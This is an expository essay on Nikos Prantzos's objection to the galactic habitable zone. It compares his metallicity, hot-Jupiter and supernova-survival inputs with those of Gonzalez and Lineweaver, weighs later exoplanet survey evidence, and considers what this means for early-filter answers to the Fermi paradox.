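# Prantzos's objection to the galactic habitable zone, and what it does to early-filter explanations of the Fermi paradox

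## The galactic habitable zone and the case for a narrow one

The galactic habitable zone is the region of a galaxy, changing over time, where astronomers think conditions allow complex life. In the Milky Way, its proponents draw it as a ring around the center that includes the Sun. Closer in, exploding stars and other hazards would cut complex life short, and farther out there would be too little rock-forming material to build a planet like Earth. The best-known calculation, from 2004, gave a ring only 2 kiloparsecs wide. (A kiloparsec, or kpc, is about 3,260 light-years, and the Sun lies roughly 8 kpc from the Galaxy's center.) The astrophysicist Nikos Prantzos replied in *On the "Galactic Habitable Zone"*, a 2006 workshop paper published in 2008, that astronomers don't yet know enough to draw the zone's limits and that it may cover nearly the whole disk.

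The width of the ring matters for the Fermi paradox, the tension between the Galaxy's many old stars and the absence of any sign of other civilizations. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the Galaxy has around 100 billion stars and that self-copying probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in it within a couple of million years, a very short time compared with the billions of years that evolution takes.

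In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) gave that name to whatever makes it so unlikely that a planet will produce a civilization that spreads visibly through space. Hanson listed nine steps, from the right kind of star system through the first self-copying molecules, single cells and large-brained animals to a wave of colonization, and argued that at least one must be much harder than it looks. The filter is early if it acts before a species reaches our stage, and late if it acts afterward. If it is early, humanity has already passed it. A narrow habitable zone would be part of an early filter, since most star systems would be unsuitable from the start and explosions would interrupt evolution in many of the rest.

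The galactic habitable zone is also part of a larger argument, the Rare Earth hypothesis, which the paleontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee set out in a book in 2000. It holds that microbes may be common but that complex life needs a rare combination of conditions, including a quiet location in the Galaxy. In PBS NOVA's *How Rare Is the Earth?*, Ward explained the difference by saying that simple organisms can live in harsh places, while complex ones need benign and stable surroundings. Ward, Brownlee and the astronomer Guillermo Gonzalez gave the galactic habitable zone its name. Their paper *The Galactic Habitable Zone I. Galactic Chemical Evolution* (2001) modeled it on the older idea of a habitable zone around a star, the band of orbits where a planet can keep liquid water on its surface.

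### Metals and the layout of the disk

Astronomers call every element heavier than helium a metal. Metallicity is the share of these elements in a star or gas cloud, usually given relative to the Sun, where they make up a little under 2 percent of the mass. The big bang produced almost only hydrogen and helium. Stars made the rest and scattered much of it by exploding, so the gas between the stars has grown richer in metals over time, fastest where stars formed fastest.

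The Milky Way has four overlapping parts. The thin disk, which contains the Sun and still forms stars, extends about 180 parsecs (some 600 light-years) on either side of its midplane. A thick disk of older stars with fewer metals extends about 600 parsecs. The central bulge is dense with stars of widely varying metallicity, and a sparse halo of very old, metal-poor stars surrounds the rest. The argument over the habitable zone is almost entirely about the thin disk, where metallicity rises steadily toward the center, by about 17 percent per kiloparsec in the measurements that Gonzalez and colleagues used.

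### The two edges

The case for a ring starts from the decline of both metals, which are needed to build planets, and stellar density with distance from the galactic center. Where stars are denser, they pose more danger to nearby planets. If both trends are real and strong enough to matter, the best conditions should lie between the hazardous inner regions and the metal-poor outer ones. This reasoning is persuasive, but the ring's inner and outer edges are difficult to quantify.

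Comets and explosions set the zone's inner edge. *Refuges for Life in a Hostile Universe* (Gonzalez, Brownlee and Ward, 2001) describes these hazards for general readers. The Sun is surrounded by a reservoir of comets called the Oort cloud, which extends about halfway to the nearest star. The Sun's gravity holds these comets so loosely that a passing star or giant gas cloud can send some in among the planets. Other stars probably have similar comet clouds. Toward the galactic center, stars pass one another more often and the metal-rich gas probably forms more comets, so planets there should suffer more impacts.

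Radiation from a supernova, the explosion of a star, can ionize the atmosphere of a distant planet and produce nitrogen oxides that destroy its ozone layer, exposing the surface to ultraviolet light. Gonzalez and colleagues placed the peak of the supernova rate at about 60 percent of the Sun's distance from the Galaxy's center, where explosions are about 1.6 times as frequent as near the Sun. A later review by Gonzalez, *Habitable Zones in the Universe* (2005), put the peak at 5 kpc, with twice the local density. An increase of that size is not much of a barrier to life by itself. The habitable zone's inner edge also depends on the Galaxy's past, when stars formed and exploded far more often. Rarer events matter too, namely gamma-ray bursts, which are short and enormously bright, and outbursts from the black hole at the Galaxy's center. Gonzalez thought the X-rays from these outbursts would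 probably affect only planets within 1 or 2 kpc of the center, though streams of energetic particles might reach farther.

Gonzalez and colleagues based the outer edge, where metals run short, on a calculation that starts with the range of masses a habitable planet can have. A planet with a tenth of Earth's mass would have a rigid outer shell more than twice as thick as Earth's, an ocean a fifth as deep and an atmosphere that escaped much faster. It would probably also lack plate tectonics, the slow movement and recycling of the crust, which returns carbon dioxide to the air and so keeps the climate steady over billions of years. They adopted a habitable range of one third to three Earth masses, which they thought was probably too generous.

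The next step connects mass to metals. In the theory of planet formation they relied on, the mass of a rocky planet grows as the 1.5 power of the amount of solid material per unit area in the disk around the young star. The power is greater than 1 because a larger planet also gathers material from a wider band. They then assumed that the amount of solid material is proportional to metallicity, Z, which gives:

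M / M(Earth) = (Z / Z(Sun))^1.5

Setting the mass to one third of Earth's gives a metallicity of (1/3)^(2/3), or 0.48 of the Sun's, which is the half-solar threshold. The same formula rules out the thick disk, where a typical star has about a quarter of the Sun's metallicity and its planets would have around 13 percent of Earth's mass. In the thin disk, with metallicity changing by 17 percent per kiloparsec, gas drops to half the solar value a little more than 4 kiloparsecs beyond the Sun.

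The calculation gives a lower limit on metal content but no upper one. A metal-rich cloud may form rocky planets that are too large, but it will probably form smaller ones too, whereas a metal-poor cloud can form only small ones. An upper limit therefore needed a different justification, and the obvious candidate was the behavior of giant planets.

The observations available in 2001 also concerned giant planets, because the leading search method could not detect planets as small as Earth. No one had found a planet around a star with less than 40 percent of the Sun's metallicity, and the Hubble Space Telescope had searched without success in 47 Tucanae, a star cluster with about a quarter of the Sun's metallicity. Those results fit the idea that planets need metals, but they do not test a threshold for rocky planets. That threshold rests on a scaling law and an assumption of proportionality.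 Gonzalez and colleagues offered the half-solar figure "very approximately" and asked for simulations to check it.

Their first estimate of the zone was not especially narrow either. In the magazine article, Gonzalez and colleagues used a somewhat stricter band of 60 to 200 percent of solar metallicity, and found that stars forming today within it generally lie between 4.5 and 11.5 kpc from the center. That region holds about 20 percent of the Galaxy's stars. To get a very thin ring, they also had to require that a star orbit close to the corotation circle, where stars go around the center at the same rate as the spiral arms. Such a star seldom crosses the arms, where massive stars explode. Gonzalez said in NASA's *Galactic Habitable Zones* (2001) that this condition alone rules out more than 95 percent of stars. In his review four years later, he acknowledged that astronomers still disagreed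 about whether the Sun is near the circle.

Gonzalez and colleagues wrote that the galactic habitable zone may provide at least part of the solution to the Fermi paradox, because complex life could be so rare and isolated that humanity is effectively alone.

### Lineweaver's formula, term by term

Three years later Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson, in *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life* (2004), put both edges into one calculation. They simulated the growth of the Milky Way from infalling gas, choosing the settings so that the model reproduced the stars, gas and metals that astronomers observe today. Then they gave a score to every combination of distance from the center and date of a star's birth:

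P_GHZ = SFR × P_metals × P_evol × P_SN

SFR is the star formation rate, included because more new stars mean more potential homes for life. The other three factors range from 0 to 1, and their product is the chance per star, the probability that a given star at some distance from the center has a planet fit for complex life. Multiplying the chance per star by the density of stars gives the number per area, which shows where most suitable planets are. These two measures can peak in different places because stars are denser toward the center. Since Lineweaver and colleagues included the star formation rate, their score measures how many suitable systems there are, so a region with many stars can score well even if the chance per star is low.

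The metals factor came from an earlier paper by Lineweaver, *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe* (2001), which combined two opposing effects. The chance of forming an Earth rises linearly with metallicity, starting from zero at a tenth of the Sun's value. The chance of losing one also rises, because stars with more metals are more likely to have hot Jupiters, giant planets that orbit very close to their stars. Many astronomers have supposed that these planets destroyed any smaller ones as they moved inward. Lineweaver compared the metallicities of 32 stars with hot Jupiters against those of ordinary Sun-like stars nearby, and estimated that about 5 percent of stars with the Sun's metallicity have a hot Jupiter, rising to about 20 percent at 1.6 times the Sun's value and more than 95 percent beyond 2.5 times.

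The probability of having an Earth is then the probability of forming one times the probability of not losing it. It rises slowly with metallicity, peaks at about 1.4 times the solar value and then falls steeply. The middle 68 percent of the distribution runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 times solar. Low metallicity counts against a star less sharply here than under the half-solar threshold, since a star with half the Sun's metallicity still has about half the Sun's probability of having an Earth. The steep fall at high metallicity is based on data from 32 stars and the assumption that a giant planet close to its star leaves no room for an Earth.

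P_evol accounts for the time complex life needs to evolve. Complex life took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and Lineweaver and colleagues treated that as typical, with a standard deviation of 1 billion years. The factor follows a cumulative normal distribution, so a star 4 billion years old gets 0.5, one of 5 billion years gets about 0.84, and one of 2 billion years gets about 0.02, which nearly excludes it.

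P_SN is the chance of surviving supernovae. It depends on the integrated supernova rate, which is the number of supernovae in a region over the 4 billion years after a star forms, relative to the number in the Sun's neighborhood. Lineweaver and colleagues called this rate the "danger factor". They set survival at about 1 where the rate is half of Earth's, at 0.5 where it is twice Earth's and at about 0 where it is four times Earth's. In their simulation the inner disk once had 20 times Earth's rate, which excludes early stars there. As the inner disk ran short of gas, fewer stars formed and exploded, so the chance of survival rose. A burst of star formation therefore adds stars that could host life but also lowers the chance that life survives nearby supernovae.

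With these inputs, the habitable zone appears about 8 billion years ago as a ring between 7 and 9 kpc from the galactic center. It consists of stars that formed between 8 and 4 billion years ago, and it widens over time as metals build up farther out and supernovae become less frequent. The zone stays centered near 8 kpc in this newer model, whereas Gonzalez and colleagues had expected it to move gradually outward.

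The edge of the ring is a 68 percent contour. It is drawn on a chart of distance from the galactic center against date of birth, where every point has a score. The contour encloses the highest-scoring part of the chart, with just enough area to include 68 percent of all the suitable systems. Almost a third of the suitable systems are therefore outside the zone by definition, and the 95 percent contour that Lineweaver and colleagues also drew encloses a larger region. The scores are relative, so the contour would not move if complex life were a million times less likely everywhere.

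Less than about 10 percent of the stars ever formed in the Milky Way fall inside the 68 percent contour. Press reports repeated this figure with slight changes. Times Higher Education's *Ample Scope for Life in the Milky Way, New Research Suggests* (2004) reported that 10 percent of the Galaxy's stars, about 30 billion, could support complex life. Brad Gibson, one of the three scientists, spoke of "a few billion stars" in China Daily (2004). The paper gives the share of stars inside a contour but does not estimate how many of them have habitable planets, let alone inhabited ones. Lineweaver and colleagues regarded 10 percent as an upper limit, because adding further hazards to the formula would shrink the zone, but a tenth of the Galaxy's stars is still a great many in which to find no sign of intelligent life.

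Their other main result was that about 75 percent of the stars in the zone are older than the Sun. The average star there is about a billion years older, which would have given any civilizations a long head start. But this result depends heavily on P_evol, which removes young stars by design. When Lineweaver and colleagues dropped that factor to map where life of any kind might exist, only about 30 percent of the stars were older than the Sun, and the average star was about a billion years younger.

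They wrote that tying the survival values to Earth was "somewhat arbitrary", because biologists have only a rough idea of how vulnerable life is to supernovae, and an incomplete extinction might speed up evolution as easily as slow it down. They called the 4-billion-year timescale highly speculative, and they did not assume that life, or complex life, is probable. They also noted that the Sun's place inside the zone is unsurprising, since they had used the Sun's surroundings as the template.

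The astrophysicist Mario Livio doubted that the exercise was possible yet. He told the journal Science, which had published the paper, that researchers hardly understand the origin of life, let alone the evolution of complex life. Times Higher Education quoted him as saying that until they do, "it is extraordinarily difficult to talk about habitable zones." His objection applies most directly to P_evol and P_SN, where the missing knowledge is biological and Earth is the only example. It applies less to P_metals, which astronomers can check by counting planets. Lineweaver and colleagues expected a direct test within a few decades, once surveys had found rocky planets at a wide range of distances from the Galaxy's center.

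## Prantzos's case that the zone's limits cannot be drawn

When Prantzos presented the paper at a workshop in Bern in April 2006, astronomers had found planets around about 170 stars near the Sun, and the smallest had about ten times Earth's mass. Prantzos argued that nobody can yet determine the zone's limits, because the effects of metals and explosions on complex life are too poorly understood. He then showed that different but equally reasonable inputs give a zone covering nearly the whole disk. This result supports his argument, since a zone that changes so much with its inputs is not well determined, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If rocky planets turned out to need plenty of metal, the wide zone would be wrong, and astronomers still wouldn't know how many supernovae complex life can withstand.

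### The chance that a star has an Earth

Prantzos calculated the chance of having an Earth-like planet in the same way as Lineweaver:

P_E = P_FE × (1 − P_HJ)

P_FE is the probability of forming an Earth and P_HJ is the probability that the star has a hot Jupiter. The two astronomers chose different values for both.

Where Lineweaver had P_FE rise with metallicity, Prantzos set it at a constant 0.4 for every star with more than a tenth of the Sun's metallicity. The figure of 0.4 has no physical basis of its own, since Prantzos picked it to match Lineweaver's total across all metallicities. What matters is that it is constant, and this came from computer simulations that a group in Bern had not yet published. In those simulations, metal-poor disks seldom made giant planets, which left plenty of solid material for small ones. For hot Jupiters, Prantzos used a formula fitted to a newer and larger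 survey:

P_HJ = 0.03 × (Z / Z(Sun))^2

The table compares the two sets of inputs. It represents Lineweaver's P_FE as a straight line rising from 0 at a tenth of the Sun's metallicity to 1 at about four times the Sun's.

| Metallicity (Sun = 1) | P_HJ, Prantzos | P_E, Prantzos | P_HJ, Lineweaver | P_E, Lineweaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.40 | about 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
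| 2 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Lineweaver's scale is relative, so the useful comparison is down each column. Between 0.3 and 2 times solar metallicity, a star's chance of having an Earth falls by about an eighth on Prantzos's inputs and rises nearly fivefold on Lineweaver's. The difference is largest for metal-poor stars. A star with 0.3 times the Sun's metallicity has less than a quarter of the Sun's chance on Lineweaver's inputs, but slightly more than the Sun's on Prantzos's. Such stars are common in the outer disk and were common everywhere early in the Galaxy's history.

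The evidence for a constant P_FE was thin. *Giant Planet Formation by Core Accretion* (Mordasini, Alibert and colleagues, 2007) is an early account of the Bern simulations. In these, metal-poor disks produced more bodies below about six Earth masses than metal-rich disks did. But every simulated planet grew from a seed of 0.6 Earth masses. The group placed seeds only where the disk held enough material to have made one, and warned that their model was incomplete at a few Earth masses and was not a model of rocky planets. A seed that large is already within the range of masses that Gonzalez and colleagues considered habitable, so the simulations are weak evidence about how often a metal-poor disk builds an Earth from scratch. They also covered only metallicities from about 0.6 to 2 times the Sun's, and Prantzos extended the result down to 0.1.

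Prantzos had a second reason to expect many Earths. Among the planets then known, small ones outnumbered large ones, with the number at each mass M falling roughly as M^−1.1. If the trend continued below the smallest planets that astronomers could detect, Earths would be common. Prantzos acknowledged that some unknown effect might end the trend, described the effect of metallicity on Earth-like planets as unknown, and offered the new inputs only as an illustration. They are good enough for that purpose. Lineweaver's straight line also rested on a few simulations and an assumption, and the data available in 2006 were not enough to choose between it and Prantzos's inputs.

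It was not even certain that hot Jupiters destroy Earths. Raymond, Mandell and Sigurdsson (2006), in *Exotic Earths*, simulated a planet of Jupiter's mass moving inward through a disk of rock and ice over 100,000 years, from 5 times the Earth's distance from the Sun to a quarter of the Earth's distance. The giant scattered much of the material outward, and over the next 200 million years some of it formed new planets. Two of the four simulations ended with a planet of at least 0.3 Earth masses in the band where water stays liquid. From these results, Raymond and colleagues found that 54 of 158 known systems with giant planets, or 34 percent, would permit such a planet.

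The result rests on only four simulations, and it would not apply if other planets flung hot Jupiters inward to their orbits. But it matters more for Lineweaver's inputs than for Prantzos's. At 2.5 times the Sun's metallicity, where Lineweaver gave 95 percent of stars a hot Jupiter, the chance of having an Earth is about 0.03. If a third of those systems kept an Earth, the chance would be about 0.23, and the steep fall at high metallicity, which counts against the inner disk, would mostly disappear.

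### How much harm supernovae do

Prantzos's argument about supernovae is mainly biological. If a supernova destroyed a planet's ozone, ultraviolet light would threaten its land animals, but a couple of meters of water absorbs that light, so most sea life would survive. On Earth, sea life took only a few hundred million years to spread onto land and evolve into dinosaurs and eventually humans, a period Prantzos put at less than 4 percent of the lifetime of a star like the Sun. A planet that lost all its land animals could therefore have new ones fairly soon. Only permanent sterilization would remove a planet from the habitable zone, and Prantzos thought that perhaps only supernovae more frequent than one every few tens of millions of years could cause it.

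Prantzos relied on Gehrels, Laird and colleagues (2003), *Ozone Depletion from Nearby Supernovae*, for the distance at which a supernova becomes dangerous. Using a NASA atmospheric model, they found that an explosion would have to occur within about 8 parsecs (26 light-years) to destroy 47 percent of the ozone, which would roughly double the harmful ultraviolet light at the surface. They estimated that this happens about 1.5 times per billion years near the Sun. Prantzos repeated the calculation with a more realistic distribution of exploding stars and got about one per billion years. Two later reviews, *Astrophysical Ionizing Radiation and the Earth* (2011) and *Galactic Effects on Habitability* (2018), give similar rates.

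Gehrels and colleagues chose a doubling of ultraviolet light as the threshold for significant biological effects. Such effects fall far short of killing all land animals, so calling these explosions "lethal" favors the case for a narrow zone. The rate also depends strongly on the distance chosen, because the number of explosions within a given distance grows with the cube of that distance. Reducing the distance from 8 parsecs to 6 lowers the rate from 1 to 0.4 per billion years. Earlier estimates for explosions within 10 parsecs ranged from 0.3 to 10 per billion years, partly because astronomers disagreed about the thickness of the layer of the disk that contains the exploding stars.

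The survival curve of Lineweaver and colleagues falls to about zero at four times the Sun's integrated supernova rate. At that rate, lethal explosions would come every 250 million years on average, and Prantzos thought this was probably more than enough time for land life to return.

That conclusion is premature, because supernovae do not come at regular intervals. If they occur at random with an average rate r, the chance that a planet has gone at least a time t without one is e^(−rt). With four explosions per billion years and a recovery time of 400 million years, this is e^(−1.6), so at any given moment only about 20 percent of planets in such a region would have had 400 million quiet years. But more than 99 percent of them would have at least one quiet stretch that long within 4 billion years. If complex life needs only one such stretch, Prantzos is right that a fourfold rate should not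 rule a planet out.

The same formula gives 67 percent at the Sun's rate, 45 percent at twice that rate and 2 percent at ten times. On these assumptions, it was reasonable for Lineweaver and colleagues to choose 0.5 for twice the Sun's rate, and for Prantzos to suggest that it would be safer to put zero at ten times. But the results depend heavily on the assumed lethal distance. At four times the Sun's rate, the 20 percent becomes 51 percent if that distance is 6 parsecs and 4 percent if it is 10.

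Recovery time is just as uncertain. *A Model of Habitability Within the Milky Way Galaxy* (Gowanlock, Patton and McConnell, 2011) allowed 0.4 to 2.25 billion years for a planet to rebuild its ozone layer and up to 1.55 billion more for animals to return to land. In the atmospheric model of Gehrels and colleagues, by contrast, the ozone lost to gamma rays had almost completely returned within seven years. *Evaluating Galactic Habitability Using High Resolution Cosmological Simulations of Galaxy Formation* (2015) set survival to zero at only twice the Sun's rate, using a formula that the paper calls "clearly oversimplified." Prantzos's argument from the average interval is weak, but the broader point that nobody knows the shape of the survival curve seems correct.

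Another of Prantzos's objections is less convincing. Prantzos found it strange that the curve gives a survival chance below 1 at the Sun's own rate, when life on Earth has survived that rate. But anyone able to raise this objection must live on a planet where complex life survived, however many other planets lost theirs. So Earth's survival shows little more than that the chance is not zero.

### The map

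To turn these probabilities into a map, Prantzos used a model of the Milky Way in which gas falls in slowly and the disk forms from the inside out. The model, which leaves out the innermost 2 kiloparsecs, reproduces the present distribution of stars, gas, star formation and metals. Prantzos warned that it is only as reliable as the observations behind it, and gave the metallicity gradient as an example. The standard value was −0.07 dex per kiloparsec, meaning that metallicity falls by about 15% with each kiloparsec outward. Daflon and Cunha (2004), in *Galactic Metallicity Gradients Derived from a Sample of OB Stars*, measured 69 young, hot stars and found an oxygen gradient of −0.031, less than half as steep.

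Prantzos did not work out how this would move the zone's outer edge. Suppose the edge lies where metallicity falls to half the solar value, and gas at the Sun's distance has solar metallicity. The logarithm of one half is −0.30, so the standard gradient puts the edge a little over 4 kpc beyond the Sun, as Gonzalez and colleagues found, and a gradient of −0.035 puts it 8.6 kpc beyond. With the Sun at 8 kpc, the edge is at 12.3 kpc in the first case and 16.6 kpc in the second. (With the Sun at 8.5 kpc, as in Lineweaver's model, the figures are about 13 and 17.) The farther edge is an extrapolation, since Daflon and Cunha's sample reached only 13.2 kpc and included just nine stars in the outer disk. Still, two published measurements put the same threshold more than 4 kpc apart, over twice the width of the ring that Lineweaver and colleagues reported.

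With Prantzos's inputs, the metallicity gradient hardly matters. The chance of forming an Earth-like planet stays constant down to a tenth of the Sun's metallicity, and even with the steeper gradient, the gas would not become that metal-poor until about 22 kpc from the galactic center, beyond almost all of the disk's stars.

In Prantzos's results, the chance per star still forms a ring. Early in the Galaxy's history the ring is narrow, because the outer disk has hardly begun to form stars and supernovae are too frequent near the center. The ring then moves outward and broadens. Today it peaks at about 10 kpc, but it is so broad that Prantzos concluded the zone covers nearly the whole disk. Even where star formation in the inner disk is heaviest, the supernova risk is now only a few times greater than near the Sun.

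When Prantzos multiplied each star's chance of having a suitable planet by the density of stars, the peak moved from about 10 kpc to the inner Galaxy. In one of the star distributions that Gowanlock and colleagues used, the density of the thin disk falls by a factor of e every 2.6 kpc, so stars are about ten times as dense at 4 kpc as at 10 kpc. Even if a star at 4 kpc had only a fifth of the chance of one at 10 kpc, the inner region would have twice as many suitable planets per area. A search for complex life would therefore do better in the inner disk. The Sun's neighborhood has no special advantage per star or per area.

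### Why the map is wider

Prantzos spends much of the paper on the supernova argument, but it did not widen the habitable zone on his map, because he kept the survival curve of Lineweaver and colleagues to make the results comparable. The zone is wider partly because of the new planet inputs, which matter most in the outer disk, where the evidence for a constant P_FE was weakest. A curve with higher odds of surviving supernovae would make the inner disk look even more habitable.

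The other important change is that Prantzos left out P_evol, the factor that allows time for complex life to evolve. The curves follow the metallicity of the gas at each date, so the curve for today describes stars that are forming now. Their planets may be suitable for complex life in 4 billion years, but they can't have any yet. This fairly maps where conditions are good, but it does not show where complex life could already exist, which the ring of 2004 was meant to show.

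Secco, Fecchio and Marzari (2019), in *Habitability on local, Galactic and cosmological scales*, tried to correct for this. They compared Lineweaver's zone for stars born about 4 billion years ago with Prantzos's zone when the Galaxy was 8 billion years old, which leaves about 5 billion years for evolution. They concluded that Prantzos's zone is only slightly larger. Their figures do not quite support this. They list 5 to 16 kpc for Prantzos and 4 to 10 or 4 to 11 kpc for Lineweaver, which gives Prantzos's ring more than twice the area of either of Lineweaver's.

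The two zones are closer in number of stars than in area. Assuming the same falling density as before and counting stars of every age, Prantzos's zone at that date, from 5 to 16 kpc, holds about 41 percent of the disk's stars, and the ring from 4 to 10 kpc holds about 44 percent. Prantzos's zone starts a little farther out, and the outer disk adds a lot of area but few stars. Secco and colleagues are therefore roughly right about the number of possible homes for life, but not about the zone's extent. The comparison is rough because Lineweaver's edge encloses a fixed share of suitable systems, while Prantzos never stated how low the chance per star must fall before a place is outside the zone.

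Secco and colleagues also objected that Prantzos probably counted star formation twice, once in the supernova rate and again in the density of stars. This seems mistaken, because a region that has formed many stars has both more supernovae and more planets, and a count of surviving planets must account for both. Lineweaver's formula, which they preferred, also uses star formation in both ways.

Prantzos concluded that the idea of a galactic habitable zone "may have little or no significance at all" and is at best a framework for organizing what we know and guess. Gowanlock and colleagues replied that scientists can already quantify the relevant factors well enough to get useful results. Their reply partly answers his conclusion, because the zone can have limits even if we are uncertain where they lie. In Prantzos's own model, the early inner disk is still hostile to life and the early outer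 disk has almost no stars. But their reply does not justify a ring 2 kpc wide, since that width depended on a planet-formation rule and a survival curve that nobody had tested.

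## What later evidence says about planets, explosions and the zone's extent

The number of confirmed planets has grown to more than 7,000 since Prantzos wrote, according to Gonzalez (2025), *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context*. That is enough to test the rule connecting metals to rocky planets. The curve for life's survival of supernovae is harder to test, because Earth is still the only inhabited planet anyone can study.

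### Planets and metals

The first good test came from Kepler, a NASA space telescope that detected planets by the slight dimming they cause when they pass in front of their stars. Spitoni, Palla and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Galactic Habitability*, cite Kepler results in which Earth-sized planets are about equally common around stars of any metallicity up to three times the Sun's. *Super-Earths and sub-Neptunes are Insensitive to Stellar Metallicity* (2020) reports a similar result for somewhat larger planets. About 30 percent of stars have planets of the kind Kepler found, and this share changes little between half and twice the Sun's metallicity. Lineweaver's chance of forming an Earth rises almost fivefold over that range, so Prantzos's constant chance fits these stars much better.

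A possible reason is that solid grains drift inward through the disk around a young star, so planets close to the star can form from material from the whole disk. That would undermine the half-solar threshold, which assumes that the supply of material is proportional to the star's metallicity.

Small, cool stars are an exception. *An Increase in Small-planet Occurrence with Metallicity for Late-type Dwarf Stars* (2020) finds that planets with 2 to 5 times Earth's radius become more common around these stars in direct proportion to metallicity. *Metallicity regulates planet formation across all masses* (2025), which compares stars with and without known planets, also finds an effect for low-mass planets. Metals therefore matter somewhat even for small planets, though far less than for giants.

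Kepler data could not settle how common planets are at low metallicity, where Prantzos's map differs most from Lineweaver's. *The California-Kepler Survey. IV* (2017) had only 16 target stars with less than 40 percent of the Sun's metallicity. A larger sample came from TESS, a later NASA telescope that covers much more of the sky. In *The First Evidence of a Host Star Metallicity Cut-off* (2024), Boley, Christiansen and colleagues searched metal-poor TESS stars for super-Earths, planets somewhat larger than Earth, on short orbits. If the trend at higher metallicity had continued, about 85,000 of these stars should have yielded 68 detections, but they found none. They concluded that at most 1.67 percent of stars with between 18 and 32 percent of the Sun's metallicity have such a planet.

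This is good evidence against extending a constant chance down to a tenth of the Sun's metallicity, as Prantzos did. It is weaker evidence about Earth-like planets, because Boley and colleagues suggest that planets on short orbits below the cutoff may be unable to grow beyond one Earth mass, which would still allow planets of Earth's mass or a little less. The survey also provides no evidence about planets as far from their stars as Earth is from the Sun.

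The cutoff hardly changes the outer disk's share of the Galaxy's suitable stars. By the rate of enrichment that Gonzalez uses, gas at the Sun's distance had about 0.09 dex less metal when the Sun formed than it does now. If metallicity falls by 0.06 dex per kiloparsec, a typical recent value, and no star with less than about a third of the Sun's metallicity has a habitable planet, then the edge for stars of the Sun's age lies about 7 kpc beyond the Sun, at 15 kpc from the center. With the decline in stellar density used earlier, only about 2 percent of the disk's stars are farther out. The model in *Super-Earths and sub-Neptunes are Insensitive to Stellar Metallicity* predicts that the drop begins at a higher metallicity, half the Sun's. Even so, gas forming stars today would not reach that level until 13 kpc, and only about 4 percent of the disk's stars are beyond that distance.

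The formula of Gonzalez and colleagues implies that a star with 39 percent of the Sun's metallicity should have planets of about a quarter of Earth's mass, but *An Ancient Brown Dwarf Transiting a Metal-Poor Thick Disk Star* (2025) notes that TOI-561, a thick-disk star with that metallicity, has a super-Earth. Planets do seem to be scarcer around thick-disk stars. *From Earths to Super-Earths* (2025) describes the deficit as notable, although it also cites Earth-sized planets that formed early in metal-poor surroundings. Some of the deficit may have another cause, since one tentative result from Kepler's later observations links it to stars' orbits in a way that metallicity alone does not explain.

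Much of this remains uncertain because metal-poor stars are rare near the Sun. Astronomers have confirmed no planets around stars in the halo, which have the least metal, but one search for small planets there had only eleven suitable stars, according to *Exoplanets in ancient stellar populations* (2026). *4MIDABLE-HR* (2026), the plan for a large survey of stellar compositions, lists the metallicity limit for planet formation as still to be measured.

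At high metallicity the evidence favors Prantzos more clearly. Hot Jupiters are much rarer than Lineweaver supposed. Gonzalez cites a survey that found them around 0.84 percent of Sun-like stars, and considers even that too high because the survey left out binary stars. Spitoni and colleagues adopt a formula in which about 16 percent of Sun-like stars at 2.5 times solar metallicity have a giant planet of any kind, whereas Lineweaver gave more than 95 percent of them a hot Jupiter. Small planets may become somewhat less common at high metallicity, since simulations in *The New Generation Planetary Population Synthesis (NGPPS) VIII* (2025) show larger planets disturbing them above about 1.25 times solar metallicity. But *Are We There Yet?* (2025) reports that super-Earths around metal-rich stars tend to occur with an outer Jupiter. None of these results supports the steep decline that counted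 against the inner disk in 2004.

### How close a supernova has to be

Barnes, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood*, take Prantzos's emphasis on permanent harm much further. They count a supernova only if it kills everything on a planet, and they treat separately the still closer explosions that would leave the planet uninhabitable for good. Their calculation starts from the energy that reaches each unit of a planet's area:

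Φ = E / (4πr²)

The explosion releases about 10^51 ergs. Barnes and colleagues estimate, to an order of magnitude, that total extinction would take 10^14 ergs per square centimeter, which Earth would receive from an explosion 0.3 parsecs (about one light-year) away. Boiling the oceans would take about 4 × 10^15 ergs per square centimeter. Permanent ruin would take 10^17, which requires an explosion 0.01 parsecs away.

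Reducing the lethal radius from the 8 parsecs of Gehrels and colleagues to 0.3 parsecs shrinks the lethal volume about 19,000-fold. If one supernova explodes within 8 parsecs of a planet every billion years, one would explode within 0.3 parsecs about every 19 trillion years. Barnes and colleagues find that, even counting close passes by other stars, only about 0.1 percent of the Milky Way's stars have been through a total extinction.

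The two distances use different thresholds for harm. Gehrels and colleagues calculated how close an explosion must be to double harmful ultraviolet light, while Barnes and colleagues calculated how close it must be to kill the last microbe. The lethal distance for complex life presumably lies somewhere in between, but nobody has shown where. The choice of distance matters a great deal even near the upper end of the range. At 4 parsecs, a planet near the Sun would meet one lethal explosion every 8 billion years, and a planet exposed to four times the Sun's rate would meet one every 2 billion.

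The local supernova rate is also uncertain. The model of Spitoni and colleagues gives an average of 0.023 supernovae per square parsec per billion years near the Sun. If these explosions occur in a layer 100 to 200 parsecs thick, between 0.25 and 0.5 per billion years would occur within 8 parsecs of the Sun, somewhat fewer than the one per billion years that Prantzos calculated.

The evidence on how much damage a nearby supernova would do is mixed. Barnes and colleagues cite later work by Melott and others on muons, particles that the supernova's cosmic rays would produce in the atmosphere. Muons could irradiate the ocean to a depth of a kilometer and would particularly affect its large animals, so the sea may be a poorer refuge than Prantzos supposed.

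On the other hand, recovery may be quick. The Late Ordovician mass extinction, which some researchers attribute to a gamma-ray burst, killed off 85 percent of marine species, but biodiversity returned to its earlier level after about 10 million years. With that recovery time and four lethal supernovae per billion years, the earlier formula for quiet periods gives 96 percent of planets undisturbed at any moment, compared with 20 percent for a recovery time of 400 million years. The Ordovician is an imperfect guide because complex animals survived and could diversify again. A planet that lost all its animals would need much longer to recover.

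### Gamma-ray bursts

Neither Lineweaver's map nor Prantzos's included gamma-ray bursts. A burst sends its energy out in two narrow jets, so it is dangerous much farther away than a supernova, but only to planets in the jets' path. Barnes and colleagues assume the jets cover 1/1,600 of the sky. This makes the energy inside them 1,600 times as concentrated and increases the distance within which a burst causes total extinction 40-fold, to 12 parsecs. They estimate that a planet in a galaxy like the Milky Way has about a one-in-a-million chance of such a hit per billion years.

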